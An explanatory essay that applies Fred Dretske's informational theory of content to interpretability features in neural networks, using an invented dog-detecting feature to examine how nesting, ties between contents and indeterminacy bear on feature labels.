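# Does a neural network feature have one meaning when several fit equally well?

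## What does it mean for a feature to have a content, and how can several fit?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. The units' values for a given input are called the network's activations. Nobody writes down in advance what each unit is for. Training adjusts the connections between units until the outputs are good, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability then try to work out what the activations stand for. Most assume that the activations divide into features, which are parts that can be more or less active and that often match something a person could name, such as a dog's head or a plural noun.

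A feature may be a single unit, usually called a neuron, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. It may also be a component found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few components from a large set. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives all three the same definition: anything that takes the network's input and returns a single number.

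A researcher who labels a feature "dog" seems to be reporting what the feature represents, which philosophers call its content. But the same activations usually fit other labels too. Philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to explain how brain states can be about things. One of them, Fred Dretske, proposed in 1981 that a state's content is the most specific piece of information it carries, and much of the later debate starts from his proposal.

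### How features get their labels

To label a feature, researchers usually run the network on many inputs, pick out those that activate the feature most, and look for what they have in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this by hand for an image classifier called InceptionV1. One neuron they found responds to dog heads seen from any angle. For a family of neurons that they took to detect curves, they also generated images to make the neurons fire, tested the neurons on artificial curves and rotated images, and examined the connections into and out of the neurons.

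That much work is impossible at scale. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to label each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. A little over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more, meaning that, by GPT-4's scoring, they accounted for most of what strongly activated the neuron. Sparse autoencoders now yield between a hundred thousand and ten million features per model, according to McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). In the standard labelling procedure, a language model receives the examples that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, and a second step checks whether the description predicts when the feature fires on new text. Some researchers add contrasting cases, as in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which gives the labelling model ten documents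 that activate the feature and ten that do not.

A feature's label depends on which examples the labeller sees. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a test on a feature with the working label "AI self-disclaimer". When independent labellers saw the four texts that most strongly activated the feature, they agreed on a description of a topic. When they saw twelve texts that the model wrote while the experimenters artificially amplified the feature, they agreed on a description of a structure that recurs across topics. The two descriptions do not contradict each other, so neither can be rejected simply as a mistake. Perhaps for this sort of reason, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats its labels as short aids for the reader rather than definitive names.

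### The feature and what it represents

The word "feature" has caused some confusion because researchers use it both for something inside the network and for something in the world. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds both uses in *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues use it for parts of the network when they write that networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", but for parts of dogs when they describe neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, confirm that the literature has no agreed definition.

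Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal item that does the representing, from the content, which is the object, property or state of affairs it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this distinction yields two research questions, one about what a network represents and one about which of its parts do the representing. A researcher can fully answer the second without answering the first. For example, they may know exactly which direction in a network's activations is at issue, and be able to predict its value on any image, but still be unsure whether it represents dogs or dog-shaped things. It is therefore best to use "feature" only for the vehicle.

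A feature's content can also be something other than a property of the input. Wattenberg and Viégas distinguish features that concern the input ("apple") from those that concern intermediate processing ("food and hunger") or the output ("reach arm"). Someone who labels features using only the inputs that activate them is likely to miss the last two kinds.

### Why correlation is usually thought too weak

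The simplest theory of content is that a feature represents whatever it correlates with. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe this as a fairly common way of speaking in machine learning and do not think it wrong. It lets researchers compare how different networks organize information without first settling what representation is. But it leaves out some of what people ordinarily expect of representation.

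The most serious problem with defining a feature's content by what it correlates with is that this leaves no room for error. Smoke means fire in the sense that it reliably occurs with fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts this "natural" meaning, which cannot be false, with the meaning of thoughts and sentences, which can. Suppose that a fox in poor light activates a feature labelled "dog". We would like to say that the feature has misrepresented the fox. But the feature correlates even better with "dog, or fox in poor light", and if that is its content, it has made no error. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to current models and argues that no amount of evidence of covariation can distinguish a correct representation from noise or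 from a merely correlated structure.

Baker and colleagues also object that correlation doesn't clearly determine what the content is. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. By the correlation test, such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and an element of a texture. This objection counts against the correlation theory only if a representation ought to have a single content, which is the point in dispute. Their first objection, about error, doesn't assume this, since a state with several contents could still be wrong about an input that falls under none of them.

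### A feature that fires on ten images

An invented example makes the candidates easier to compare. There are 100 images, each equally likely to come up. Twenty show mammals, and ten of those show dogs. Four of the dog images show poodles. A canine snout is visible in all ten dog images and in no others. A leash appears in nine of the dog images and in one image without a dog. A feature fires on the ten dog images and on nothing else.

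| Candidate content | Images that have it | Of the 10 images on which the feature fires, how many have it | Of the images that have it, how many make the feature fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Canine snout | 10 | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mammal | 20 | 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Leash | 10 | 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Poodle | 4 | 4 | 4 of 4 |

One content is nested in another when the second guarantees the first, by the meaning of the words or by a law of nature. "Mammal" is nested in "dog", and "dog" is nested in "poodle". So a mammal is certain to be present whenever the feature fires, although the feature does not fire for half the mammals. "Mammal" therefore fits as well as "dog" if firing only has to guarantee the content, but not if the content also has to guarantee firing. Oikarinen and colleagues give a similar case, a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear,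 a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both get the maximum score if the score is based only on strongly activating inputs.

Labels for real features compete in this way. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature that one labelling system described as web development instructions and another as the programming language Dart. Texts written to fit the first label did not activate the feature, while texts written to fit the second activated it strongly. In another case, the label was third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. "Web development instructions" and "third-person singular verbs" were both too broad to predict the features' behaviour, as "mammal" is for the ten-image feature.

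Dog and snout are coextensive contents, meaning that each is present in exactly the images where the other is, so we cannot choose between them by counting over the 100 images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives examples in which two properties go together with different degrees of necessity. Having three sides and having three angles go together by logic, while having a heart and having a kidney go together, on Fodor's assumption, by natural law. Flies and small, dark, moving things go together only in the surroundings of a particular frog. Dog and snout are like the frog example because they go together only in this collection of images. A dog photographed from behind shows no snout, and a wolf has a canine snout without being a dog, but the collection happens to contain neither picture.

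Dogs and leashes usually appear together in the 100 images, but one image shows a dog without a leash and another shows a leash without a dog. The feature is active on the first and inactive on the second. Researchers with fewer images might not have noticed that it responds to dogs rather than leashes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined a feature that seemed to represent reasoning because it was active in passages of step-by-step problem solving. It turned out to respond to technical and geometric vocabulary that often appears in such passages, and it fired just as strongly on a description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle.

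### Polysemantic features

All of these cases differ from the better-known case of polysemantic features, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input. For example, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. They looked for a subtle property shared by all three and concluded that there was none. The different kinds of input occur on different occasions, so one can sort the activating inputs into groups and describe each group separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) automates this sorting for neurons in language models, and its descriptions track activation better than those of methods that write a single description in one pass.

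Sorting the images for the ten-image feature cannot separate the dogs from the snouts, because each of the ten images shows a dog, a mammal and a snout together. Several descriptions therefore fit the same images, even though the feature is very clean by ordinary standards.

McCann notes the converse, that one label can fit many features. Of 722 features that human experts had labelled in two language models, 101 were labelled "plural nouns", and these were spread over 18 layers. So even an accurate label may not identify the feature it describes. This is a shortcoming of the labels, and it would remain even if every feature had exactly one content.

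### Probability, entropy and mutual information

Informational accounts of content use basic probability. In the example, the probability of a property is the share of the 100 images that have it, so P(dog) is 0.1. A conditional probability is the share within a smaller group of images. P(mammal | fires), the probability of a mammal given that the feature fires, is 1, because all ten images on which it fires show mammals. P(fires | mammal), the probability that the feature fires given a mammal, is 0.5.

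Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable, on average, before learning its value. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the standard definition,

H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of x. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Whether the feature fires is much easier to guess, since it stays silent nine times in ten, and the entropy is only about 0.47 bits.

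Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x | y),

where H(x | y) is the uncertainty about x that remains, on average, once y is known. Learning whether an image shows a dog settles whether the feature fires, so nothing remains and the mutual information is the full 0.47 bits. Learning whether it shows a mammal helps less. If it does not, the feature is certainly silent. If it does, which happens in 20 images out of 100, the chances are even and a whole bit of uncertainty is left. The average remainder is 0.2 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.27. The measure is symmetric: the feature tells an observer as much about mammals as mammals tell about the feature.

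The same arithmetic applies to labels. Picking out one of McCann's 722 features takes about 9.5 bits. A feature's label supplies 6.65 of those bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

A tie is a case in which two or more contents meet an account's test equally well. Some ties only reflect a shortage of evidence. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety whose ripe apples tend to be red and whose green apples are unripe. A brain response to colour could then be mistaken for a response to ripeness. Repeating the experiment with a variety that can be green even when ripe would help tell the two apart. Philosophers call the original situation underdetermination, meaning that the evidence so far does not show which content the response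 has, though there may well be a fact about it. The tie between dog and snout might be of this kind, and a picture of a dog from behind, with its snout hidden, would test it. The same kind of test is impossible for dog and mammal, because every dog is a mammal.

Indeterminacy is the more radical possibility that no fact makes one of the candidates the right one. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, explains how a theory of content can lead to indeterminacy. Such a theory gives the condition a state must meet to have each possible content. If a state meets the conditions for two contents, the theory assigns it both. Bergman's toy example is a theory on which a thought is about whatever helped to cause it. His thought that his mother is tall was caused partly by her height and partly by his being at his parents' house for Christmas, so by this theory both are its contents.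 Further study of his brain would not remove either. The theory still rules out many contents, such as the first man on the moon, who had no part in causing the thought.

The example also shows where opponents can object. A theory that leaves contents indeterminate proves that they are indeterminate only if the theory is correct and complete, and a critic may reply that it omits the condition that would have determined them. Most philosophers have sided with the critic, at least in treating indeterminacy as a fault to be repaired. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls it one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content, which try to explain content without presupposing anything that already has meaning. Bergman is unusual in arguing that a theory can be acceptable even if it leaves content indeterminate.

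A tie therefore allows three verdicts. The feature may have one content, because some further fact favours one candidate. It may have several, because every tied candidate qualifies; Bergman observes that one vehicle can coherently have more than one content. Or it may have none, because only a sole winner could qualify. Bergman reserves "indeterminacy" for the second verdict, but the broader sense used above also covers the third, since in both cases no fact singles out one candidate.

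Which verdict we choose affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a picture of a wolf with a visible snout makes the ten-image feature fire. The feature has misrepresented the wolf if its content is dog, but not if its content is snout. If it has both contents, it is wrong about dog and right about snout. If it has no content, it cannot be wrong.

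## How does Dretske get from many pieces of information to one content?

Fred Dretske first defines what it takes for a signal to carry a piece of information. By his definition every signal carries many pieces, and he then picks out the most specific one as the signal's content. In his view information existed before minds did, and minds developed out of it, so his definition cannot rely on anyone interpreting the signal. He developed the account in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and summarized it in his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983).

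### When a signal carries a piece of information

Dretske starts from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver set out in 1949. It measures how much information passes from a source to a receiver on average, as mutual information does. But an average has no content. We can average the amounts of information in two messages, Dretske points out, but there is no average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. So he keeps the conditional probabilities that the theory relies on and applies them to single signals. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

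P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is something at the source, F is a property, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left if the probability of this, given the gauge's reading, is 1. The second condition excludes anything that was certain without the signal. Dretske explains k with a chess example. A message that a knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another only for a player who already knows it must be on one of the two.

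For the feature that fires on ten of 100 images, we can leave k out. When the feature fires, the probabilities of a dog and of a canine snout each rise from 0.1 to 1, and the probability of a mammal rises from 0.2 to 1, so the feature carries all three pieces of information. The probability of a leash rises only to 0.9 and that of a poodle only to 0.4, so it carries neither.

These figures are shares of a collection of images, but Dretske requires the signal to depend lawfully on its source. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room but not of yours, even if both rooms are at 72°F, because it would read 72°F whatever the temperature in yours. Similarly, if all the spheres in some place are plastic by accident, a brain state can carry the information that a thing is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. So if dogs and snouts go together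 only because of which pictures someone happened to collect, the feature may carry information about only one of them. The shares count as probabilities in Dretske's sense only if the 100 images are all the possibilities, so I will assume that for now.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske gives three reasons for not accepting a lower threshold. Suppose the threshold were 0.9 and a signal gave F and G each a probability of 0.91. The signal would carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G. But the probability that s is both could be as low as 0.82 (about 0.83 if F and G are independent). The signal would then not carry the information that s is both F and G, which Dretske finds unacceptable.

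A lower threshold would also violate what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. If each of the two steps has a probability of 0.91, the probability of A given C can again fall to about 0.83, which is below the threshold even though each step meets it. With ten such steps, the probability would be about 0.39 if A is never true when a step fails. Dretske thinks information could not flow at all if a chain could lose it in this way without any single step losing it.

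His remaining reason is about knowledge. If we draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we do not know without looking that it is red. Dretske asks why we should say that we have the information that it is red. Raising the threshold to just below 1 would not help, because in a fair lottery with a million tickets, the holder of a losing ticket does not know before the draw that it will lose.

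The arithmetic is correct, but it is a reason to reject a lower threshold only if we already think that pieces of information must combine and travel without loss. Someone could reasonably say that information gets worse as it is passed along, as photocopies of photocopies do. The bag and lottery examples are persuasive as claims about knowledge, which is what Dretske wanted to explain in that part of the book. They are less relevant to someone who only wants to find out what a feature represents.

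### Does anything have a probability of 1?

The main objection to such a high threshold is that no real-world signal would meet it. The spring in a measuring instrument might weaken, the resistance of its leads might change, or a prankster might interfere. If we count all of these as possibilities, the instrument never carries any information.

Dretske replies that communication engineers treat the spring and the leads as fixed, and ask how the reading varies with the quantity measured. He calls this fixed background the channel conditions. He compares this to how we use the word "empty", since no refrigerator would ever be empty if dust, molecules and radiation all counted as things. But we cannot ignore a possibility just because it is unlikely. If Jimmy has a twin brother who could have come through the door instead, then seeing Jimmy come in does not carry the information that it is Jimmy,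 even if the twin is rarely home at that hour.

The reply raises the question of what decides which possibilities count. Dretske admits that this is partly arbitrary or pragmatic, but he doesn't think it a fault because he finds the same element in our ordinary concept of knowledge. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, considers it much more serious. He argues that a signal carries information only relative to an idealisation (a choice of what to treat as the possible states of the source), and that Dretske's failure to recognize this undermines several of his conclusions.

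The ten-image feature shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose we add a picture of a wolf with a visible snout, and the feature fires on it. The probability that a dog is present when the feature fires is now 10/11, or about 0.91, so the feature no longer carries the information that a dog is present, even when it fires on one of the original ten dogs. It still carries the information that there is a snout and that there is a mammal. If we then declare wolves irrelevant, it again carries the information that a dog is present, although nothing inside the network has changed.

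Chater also concludes that Shannon's theory contributes little to the account. Once the threshold is 1, only the possibilities a signal rules out matter, and he restates the definition in ordinary propositional logic. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) translates the definition into modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, and uses the translation to analyse channel conditions and relevant alternatives.

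### Why there is always more than one piece

Even with a strict threshold, a signal can carry more than one piece of information. In Dretske's example, a signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, that it is a parallelogram, that it is not a circle, and that it is either a circle or a square. All of these must be true if the thing is a square.

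Laws and wiring, like definitions, can make a signal that carries one piece of information carry another as well. If the sound reaching someone's ears carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound carries that information too. In Dretske's terms, the information about the button is nested in the information about the bell.

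Dretske distinguishes information from meaning, so he does not see this as a defect. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that he won't come. His saying them may also carry the information that he speaks English or doesn't like the host. A theory of content therefore has to explain how one of the many pieces of information becomes the content.

### Analog and digital form

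Dretske's explanation relies on a distinction between digital and analog ways of carrying information, which he sets out in the book's chapter *Sensation and Perception* (1981). A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. If it also carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form. Engineers usually use the words differently, calling a representation analog if it varies continuously, like a speedometer's pointer, and digital if it has separate states, like a warning light.

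Suppose we want to tell someone that there is coffee in a cup. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries this information in digital form, since the listener learns nothing more specific about the cup. A photograph carries it in analog form, because it cannot show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's size and colour. The photograph also carries some information in digital form, but only an enormously long sentence could express it.

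A more mechanical example is a device that helps learner drivers change gear. A speedometer registers one of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and a converter then sounds one of four tones:

| Speed in mph | Tone |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | Lowest |
| 15 to 24 | Second |
| 25 to 49 | Third |
| 50 to 99 | Highest |

At 43 mph the speedometer carries about 6.65 bits of information about the speed. The third tone carries only 2 bits, because it narrows 100 possibilities down to 25. Losing the rest lets the device treat 32 mph and 43 mph alike. Dretske thinks that all classification and recognition works this way, and that a system which passed on everything it received would not have recognized anything. A child with good eyesight may receive more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher. The child lacks only the ability to extract the information that it is a daffodil.

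The ten-image feature is like the tone. Counted the same way, its firing carries about 3.3 bits, since it narrows 100 images down to ten. The mutual information is lower, at 0.47 bits, because it is an average that includes the many images on which the feature does not fire. The feature fires equally for poodles and other dogs, so it loses the information about breed that was in the image.

### The most specific piece

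What Dretske calls the semantic content of a structure is the information it carries in "completely" digital form. Chater quotes the definition from the book. The semantic content of a structure S is that t is F if and only if

(a) the information that t is F is among the pieces that S carries, and

(b) this piece is not nested in any other piece that S carries.

Clause (b) is stricter than the definition of digital form, which considers only information about the same object. If the most specific information the doorbell's sound carries about the button is that someone is pressing it, the sound carries that information in digital form. But that information is nested in information about a different object, the bell, so clause (b) prevents it from being the semantic content.

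Clause (b) also causes a problem if we take it literally. Suppose a feature fires only when there is a dog. The presence of a dog is then nested in the fact that the feature is firing. Chater points out that, by this reasoning, no fact about the outside world could be the semantic content of anything, because every such fact is nested in the state of whatever carries the information. One repair he considers is to exclude facts about the receiver's own state.

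We can now apply the repaired definition to the ten-image feature. Leash and poodle fail clause (a), because their probabilities are below 1 when the feature fires. Mammal meets clause (a) but fails clause (b), because the feature also carries the information that there is a dog, and mammal is nested in dog. If these were the only candidates, the content would be dog, as most people would expect. Snout is a problem because, within the collection, dog and snout are each nested in the other.

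### How learning makes error possible

So far the account leaves no room for mistakes, because if the probability that s is F is 1, then s is F. Dretske accepts that false information is not a kind of information, any more than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. But beliefs can be false, so the content of a belief cannot simply be the information it carries at the time.

Dretske distinguishes a type of structure from its particular occurrences. On a map, blue ink means water because mapmakers use it to carry the information that there is water in a certain place. A patch of blue still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. Nobody assigns such roles to structures in the brain, and Dretske proposes that they acquire them through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and gives feedback until the child has an internal structure that responds consistently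 to the information that something is a bird. From then on, every occurrence of that structure has the content that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", this occurrence carries no information that a bird is present, since there isn't one. But it belongs to a type that developed to carry such information, so it misrepresents the airplane as a bird.

The content then depends on what happened during the learning period, and the best-known objections concern this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces them to Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984). Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before they settle down, and perhaps people never stop learning, so there seems to be no principled point at which the period ends. Even if there were one, a child who had just finished learning about dogs might see a fox and take it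 for a dog. The same fox would have triggered the same structure a day earlier, while she was still learning. This brings back the disjunction problem, since we could equally well say that she had learned to recognize anything that was a dog or a fox. Appealing to her teacher's intention to teach her about dogs would explain the content of her thoughts by the content of the teacher's.

Dretske does not reply to these objections in the précis, which appeared before Fodor's paper. He does allow there that a concept may become more refined over time, so he may not need learning to end at a definite point. But then the content may change too, and it may be unclear whether a given response was a mistake at the time. A defender might argue that if the fox had turned up a day earlier, the teacher would have corrected the child. But the correction must follow some standard, and it is hard to see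 what that could be other than what the teacher meant to teach. Dretske later relied more on the function of a state.

Other philosophers kept the idea that a concept's history helps determine its content. Artiga (2012) describes a theory by Jesse Prinz, inspired by Dretske's learning period, on which a concept is about something only if that thing caused the concept to arise. A concept acquired from water would therefore be about water, not about an imaginary liquid that looks the same and would trigger the concept just as reliably.

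### Water and oxygen

Dretske also has to explain why the content of a learned concept is not some other property that was present in every lesson. He considers a child learning the concept of water. By a law of nature, all water contains oxygen atoms, so every signal she learns from also carries the information that oxygen is present. Why, then, is her concept not a concept of oxygen?

Dretske answers that she has not become sensitive to the information about oxygen, which we can show by testing her with things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust and air. If she does not respond to them as she does to water, she had not learned to detect oxygen. He adds that the content depends on which properties of the signal cause the response. In his example, a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. If the pattern makes you believe that your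 friend has arrived, then the information that he has arrived caused your belief. The same knocks may frighten a fly, but the information does not cause its fright, because any knocks of that loudness would have had the same effect.

The 100 images already include such a test for the ten-image feature. Every picture of a dog is also a picture of a mammal, but ten of the pictures show mammals that are not dogs, and the feature does not activate on any of them. These pictures serve the same purpose as the rust and the air, which contain oxygen but no water. The test requires cases where one property occurs without the other, so it cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together.

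### Why the bell and not the eardrum?

There are usually many steps between an object and the internal state that represents it. When someone presses a doorbell, a circuit closes, the bell rings, the air vibrates, the listener's eardrums vibrate, and the listener has an auditory experience. By the xerox principle, the experience can carry information about every step. We would ordinarily say that the listener hears the bell, and Dretske has to explain why they hear the bell rather than the button or their eardrums.

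The blog post *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?* collects Dretske's answers from the book. He rules out the button as what the listener hears by asking what would happen if a short circuit made the bell ring at random. The listener's experience would still carry information about the bell, but not about the button. Its information about the button depends on the link between button and bell, while its information about the bell does not. Dretske calls the representation of the bell primary and that of the button secondary. If the button were rusty and squeaked loudly, the listener might hear it directly, whether or not it was connected to the bell.

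This cannot rule out the eardrums, because the information about the bell depends on them just as the information about the button depends on the bell. To rule them out, Dretske appeals to perceptual constancy. When a friend walks away from us, the friend's image on our retinas shrinks, but the friend doesn't seem to shrink. Our experience stays much the same while the stimulation of our sense organs varies a great deal. The experience therefore carries information about the object but not about any particular pattern of stimulation, since the probability of that pattern, given the experience, is below 1.

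Similarly, Dretske says, someone may come to believe that Elmer died by reading it in the newspaper, hearing it from a friend or seeing it happen, and the belief itself carries no information about which. In a voltmeter, by contrast, voltage can move the pointer only through a current, a magnetic field and a turning force on the armature. The pointer's position therefore carries information about all of these intermediate events, which is why, according to Dretske, voltmeters do not believe anything.

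Dan Ryder objects, in the comments on the post, that constancy rules out each particular pattern of stimulation but not the disjunction of all the patterns that produce the experience (this one, or that one, or another). The experience carries information about the disjunction at least as reliably as it does about the bell. We can't exclude the disjunction just for being disjunctive, because some contents are. The word "jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

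In the artificial network InceptionV1, the neuron that responds to dog heads from any angle shows something like constancy, since its firing does not guarantee any particular arrangement of pixels. But the network computes the neuron's value from the pixels alone, so the neuron's firing guarantees that the pixels form one of a certain very large set of arrangements. If it also guarantees that a dog is present, then the presence of a dog is nested in the fact about the pixels, and by clause (b) dog is not the content.

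Dretske answered an objection of this kind in a later article, *Misrepresentation*. As an animal learns, the set of stimuli that trigger an internal state changes, but the thing they are signs of stays the same. Dretske argues that if the state has one constant function, it must be to indicate that thing and not the changing set. Ryder doubts that the function has to be constant, since concepts often change their content as people learn. Even if it is, he adds, the disjunction of every stimulus the animal will ever learn to use also stays constant.

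## What does Dretske's account say when two contents tie?

Dretske defines the semantic content of a structure as a piece of information that the structure carries and that is not nested in any other piece it carries. Exactly one piece meets this definition when nesting orders all the pieces in a single line from least to most specific. But nesting does not always produce such an order. For example, it does not order dog and snout this way in the 100 images.

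### How nesting orders contents

One content, p, is nested in another, q, if P(p | q) = 1. Every content is nested in itself. Nesting is also transitive, so since mammal is nested in dog and dog in poodle, mammal is nested in poodle. Sometimes neither of two contents is nested in the other. Two different contents can also each be nested in the other, and Chater then says that they "track" each other. When someone tosses a British coin, "the coin fell heads" and "the Queen's head faces up" track each other.

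Unrelated contents turn out not to tie. Suppose that 30 of the 100 images show outdoor scenes, including all ten dogs and four of the ten other mammals. When the feature fires, it is certain that there is a mammal and certain that the scene is outdoors. Neither content is nested in the other, because some of the mammals are indoors and some of the outdoor scenes have no mammal. The two seem to be rivals. But with a threshold of 1, a signal that carries two pieces of information also carries them together, so the feature carries the information that there is a mammal outdoors. That is true of only 14 images, and both "mammal" and "outdoors" are nested in it. By clause (b), neither of them is the content. (Nor is "mammal outdoors", since "dog" is more specific still.)

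The same reasoning works in general. Say that q beats p if p is nested in q but q is not nested in p. Now suppose that a signal carries both p and q and that nothing it carries beats either. It also carries "p and q", in which p is nested. Since "p and q" does not beat p, it must in turn be nested in p:

P(p and q | p) = 1, and therefore P(q | p) = 1.

The same argument starting from q gives P(p | q) = 1. So any two unbeaten contents are nested in each other, and only such pairs truly tie.

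The argument depends on "p and q" being a possible content. Dretske writes contents in the form "s is F", which describes one object. Chater imagines someone crying out as a bridge collapses and a car on it falls into the river. The cry may carry information about both the bridge and the car, and "the bridge has collapsed and the car is in the river" does not describe a single object. He argues that information theory does not require Dretske's restriction, and he restates the definition for any proposition. The restriction matters less for a feature in an image classifier, because we can state all the candidate contents as descriptions of the same image.

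### Choosing from a fixed list of labels

A tie can arise when someone labels features from a fixed list that lacks the combined label. Suppose the list contains "mammal" and "outdoors" but neither "mammal outdoors" nor "dog". Nothing on the list beats "mammal" or "outdoors", and neither is nested in the other, so they tie. Adding one label to the list would end the tie without changing the network.

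Chater would expect this, since he thinks content is always relative to the possibilities we choose to distinguish. He illustrates this with a photograph of a cup of coffee, which Dretske used as an example of information in analog form. If we sort photographs only by whether the cup has coffee in it, the photograph carries that information and nothing more specific, so it carries it in digital form, just as the sentence does.

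A very long list also causes a problem, because odd descriptions can beat "dog". Suppose the feature had missed one of the ten dogs, which was lying under a table. "Dog that is not under a table" would then beat "dog". If the list had a description for every possible set of images, the most specific content would always be the one that describes exactly the images on which the feature fires, however odd, and "dog" could at best tie with it. To get the answer "dog" for a slightly imperfect dog detector, we have to leave the odd descriptions off the list, and Dretske's definition gives no reason to do so.

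### Ties by meaning, by law and by accident

Contents can be nested in each other for several reasons, and the reason affects whether a signal could ever carry one without the other. A square is by definition an equilateral rectangle, so no signal could carry the information that something is a square without also carrying the information that it is an equilateral rectangle. Such ties are easy to overlook. Aydede and Güzeldere, in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, take a concept's semantic content to be the most specific information it carries. In their example, identifying a shape as an isosceles triangle also carries less specific information, such as that the shape has three sides. But a triangle has two equal sides if and only if it has two equal angles, so "triangle with two equal angles" is exactly as specific as "isosceles triangle".

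The usual example of a tie by natural law is water and H₂O, but many philosophers think that water is H₂O, which would make them one property with two names. In *Information and Content*, Cohen instead supposes that the laws of nature guarantee that all aardvarks, and only aardvarks, are nocturnal, burrowing African mammals that eat termites. A signal that carried the information that an aardvark was present would then also carry the information that such a mammal was present. Dretske accepts this consequence and counts it as one of the ways in which information falls short of belief, since we can believe that something has one property without believing that it has another, even if a law connects the two.

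Dog and snout go together only by accident of the collection, so by Dretske's standards they may not be tied at all.

### Does a regularity in the training data count as lawful?

As in Dretske's example of the spheres that are plastic by accident, a network's features do not carry information about snouts just because every dog in the training data happens to show one. The network responds to pixels in a perfectly regular way, but the link between the pixels and the dogs has to be lawful too.

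What matters, then, is how the feature would respond to pictures that are not in the collection. So let us drop the assumption that the 100 images are all the possibilities, and add a dog photographed from behind and a wolf with its snout showing. There are now 11 dogs and 11 snouts, and four possible outcomes:

| New pictures on which the feature fires | Probability of a dog when it fires | Probability of a snout when it fires | Most specific content |
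|---|---|---|---|
| Dog from behind | 1 | 10/11 | Dog |
| Wolf | 10/11 | 1 | Snout |
| Both | 11/12 | 11/12 | Dog or snout |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | Dog with its snout showing |

None of the four leaves a tie between dog and snout, so the apparent tie in the original 100 images was only underdetermination.

Some regularities in training data are not coincidences, however. Suppose the pictures come from a camera fixed above the food bowls in a kennel, where every dog faces the lens. If a different dog had come to eat, its snout would have shown too, so the regularity supports the kind of "what if" claim that Dretske requires. He also allows us to treat stable background conditions as fixed, and the position of the camera could be one of them. For a network that only receives pictures from this camera, dog and snout would be tied until someone moved it. To tell whether a regularity counts as lawful,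 we therefore need to know how it arose and where the network will be used, as well as what the data contain.

### Why the strict definition leaves no content

When two contents are truly tied, clause (b) of the definition excludes both. Chater illustrates this with two playing cards that lean against each other in an upside-down V, so that if either falls, both do. An observer shouts "Left card up" whenever the left card is up. The information that the left card is up is nested in the information that the right card is up, and vice versa. Neither can therefore be the semantic content of the shout, so the shout has no semantic content.

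Cohen reaches the same result for all properties that necessarily go together. He reports that Dretske concedes, in a note to his book, that a signal cannot have one of the two contents without the other. Many philosophers find even this hard to accept, but Cohen points out that the definition has the worse consequence that the signal cannot have either content.

The definition also excludes the disjunctive content "p or q", which Cohen leaves open as a possibility. If p and q always occur together, "p or q" is true exactly when p is, so it is nested in p, which the signal also carries. The same reasoning excludes "p and q".

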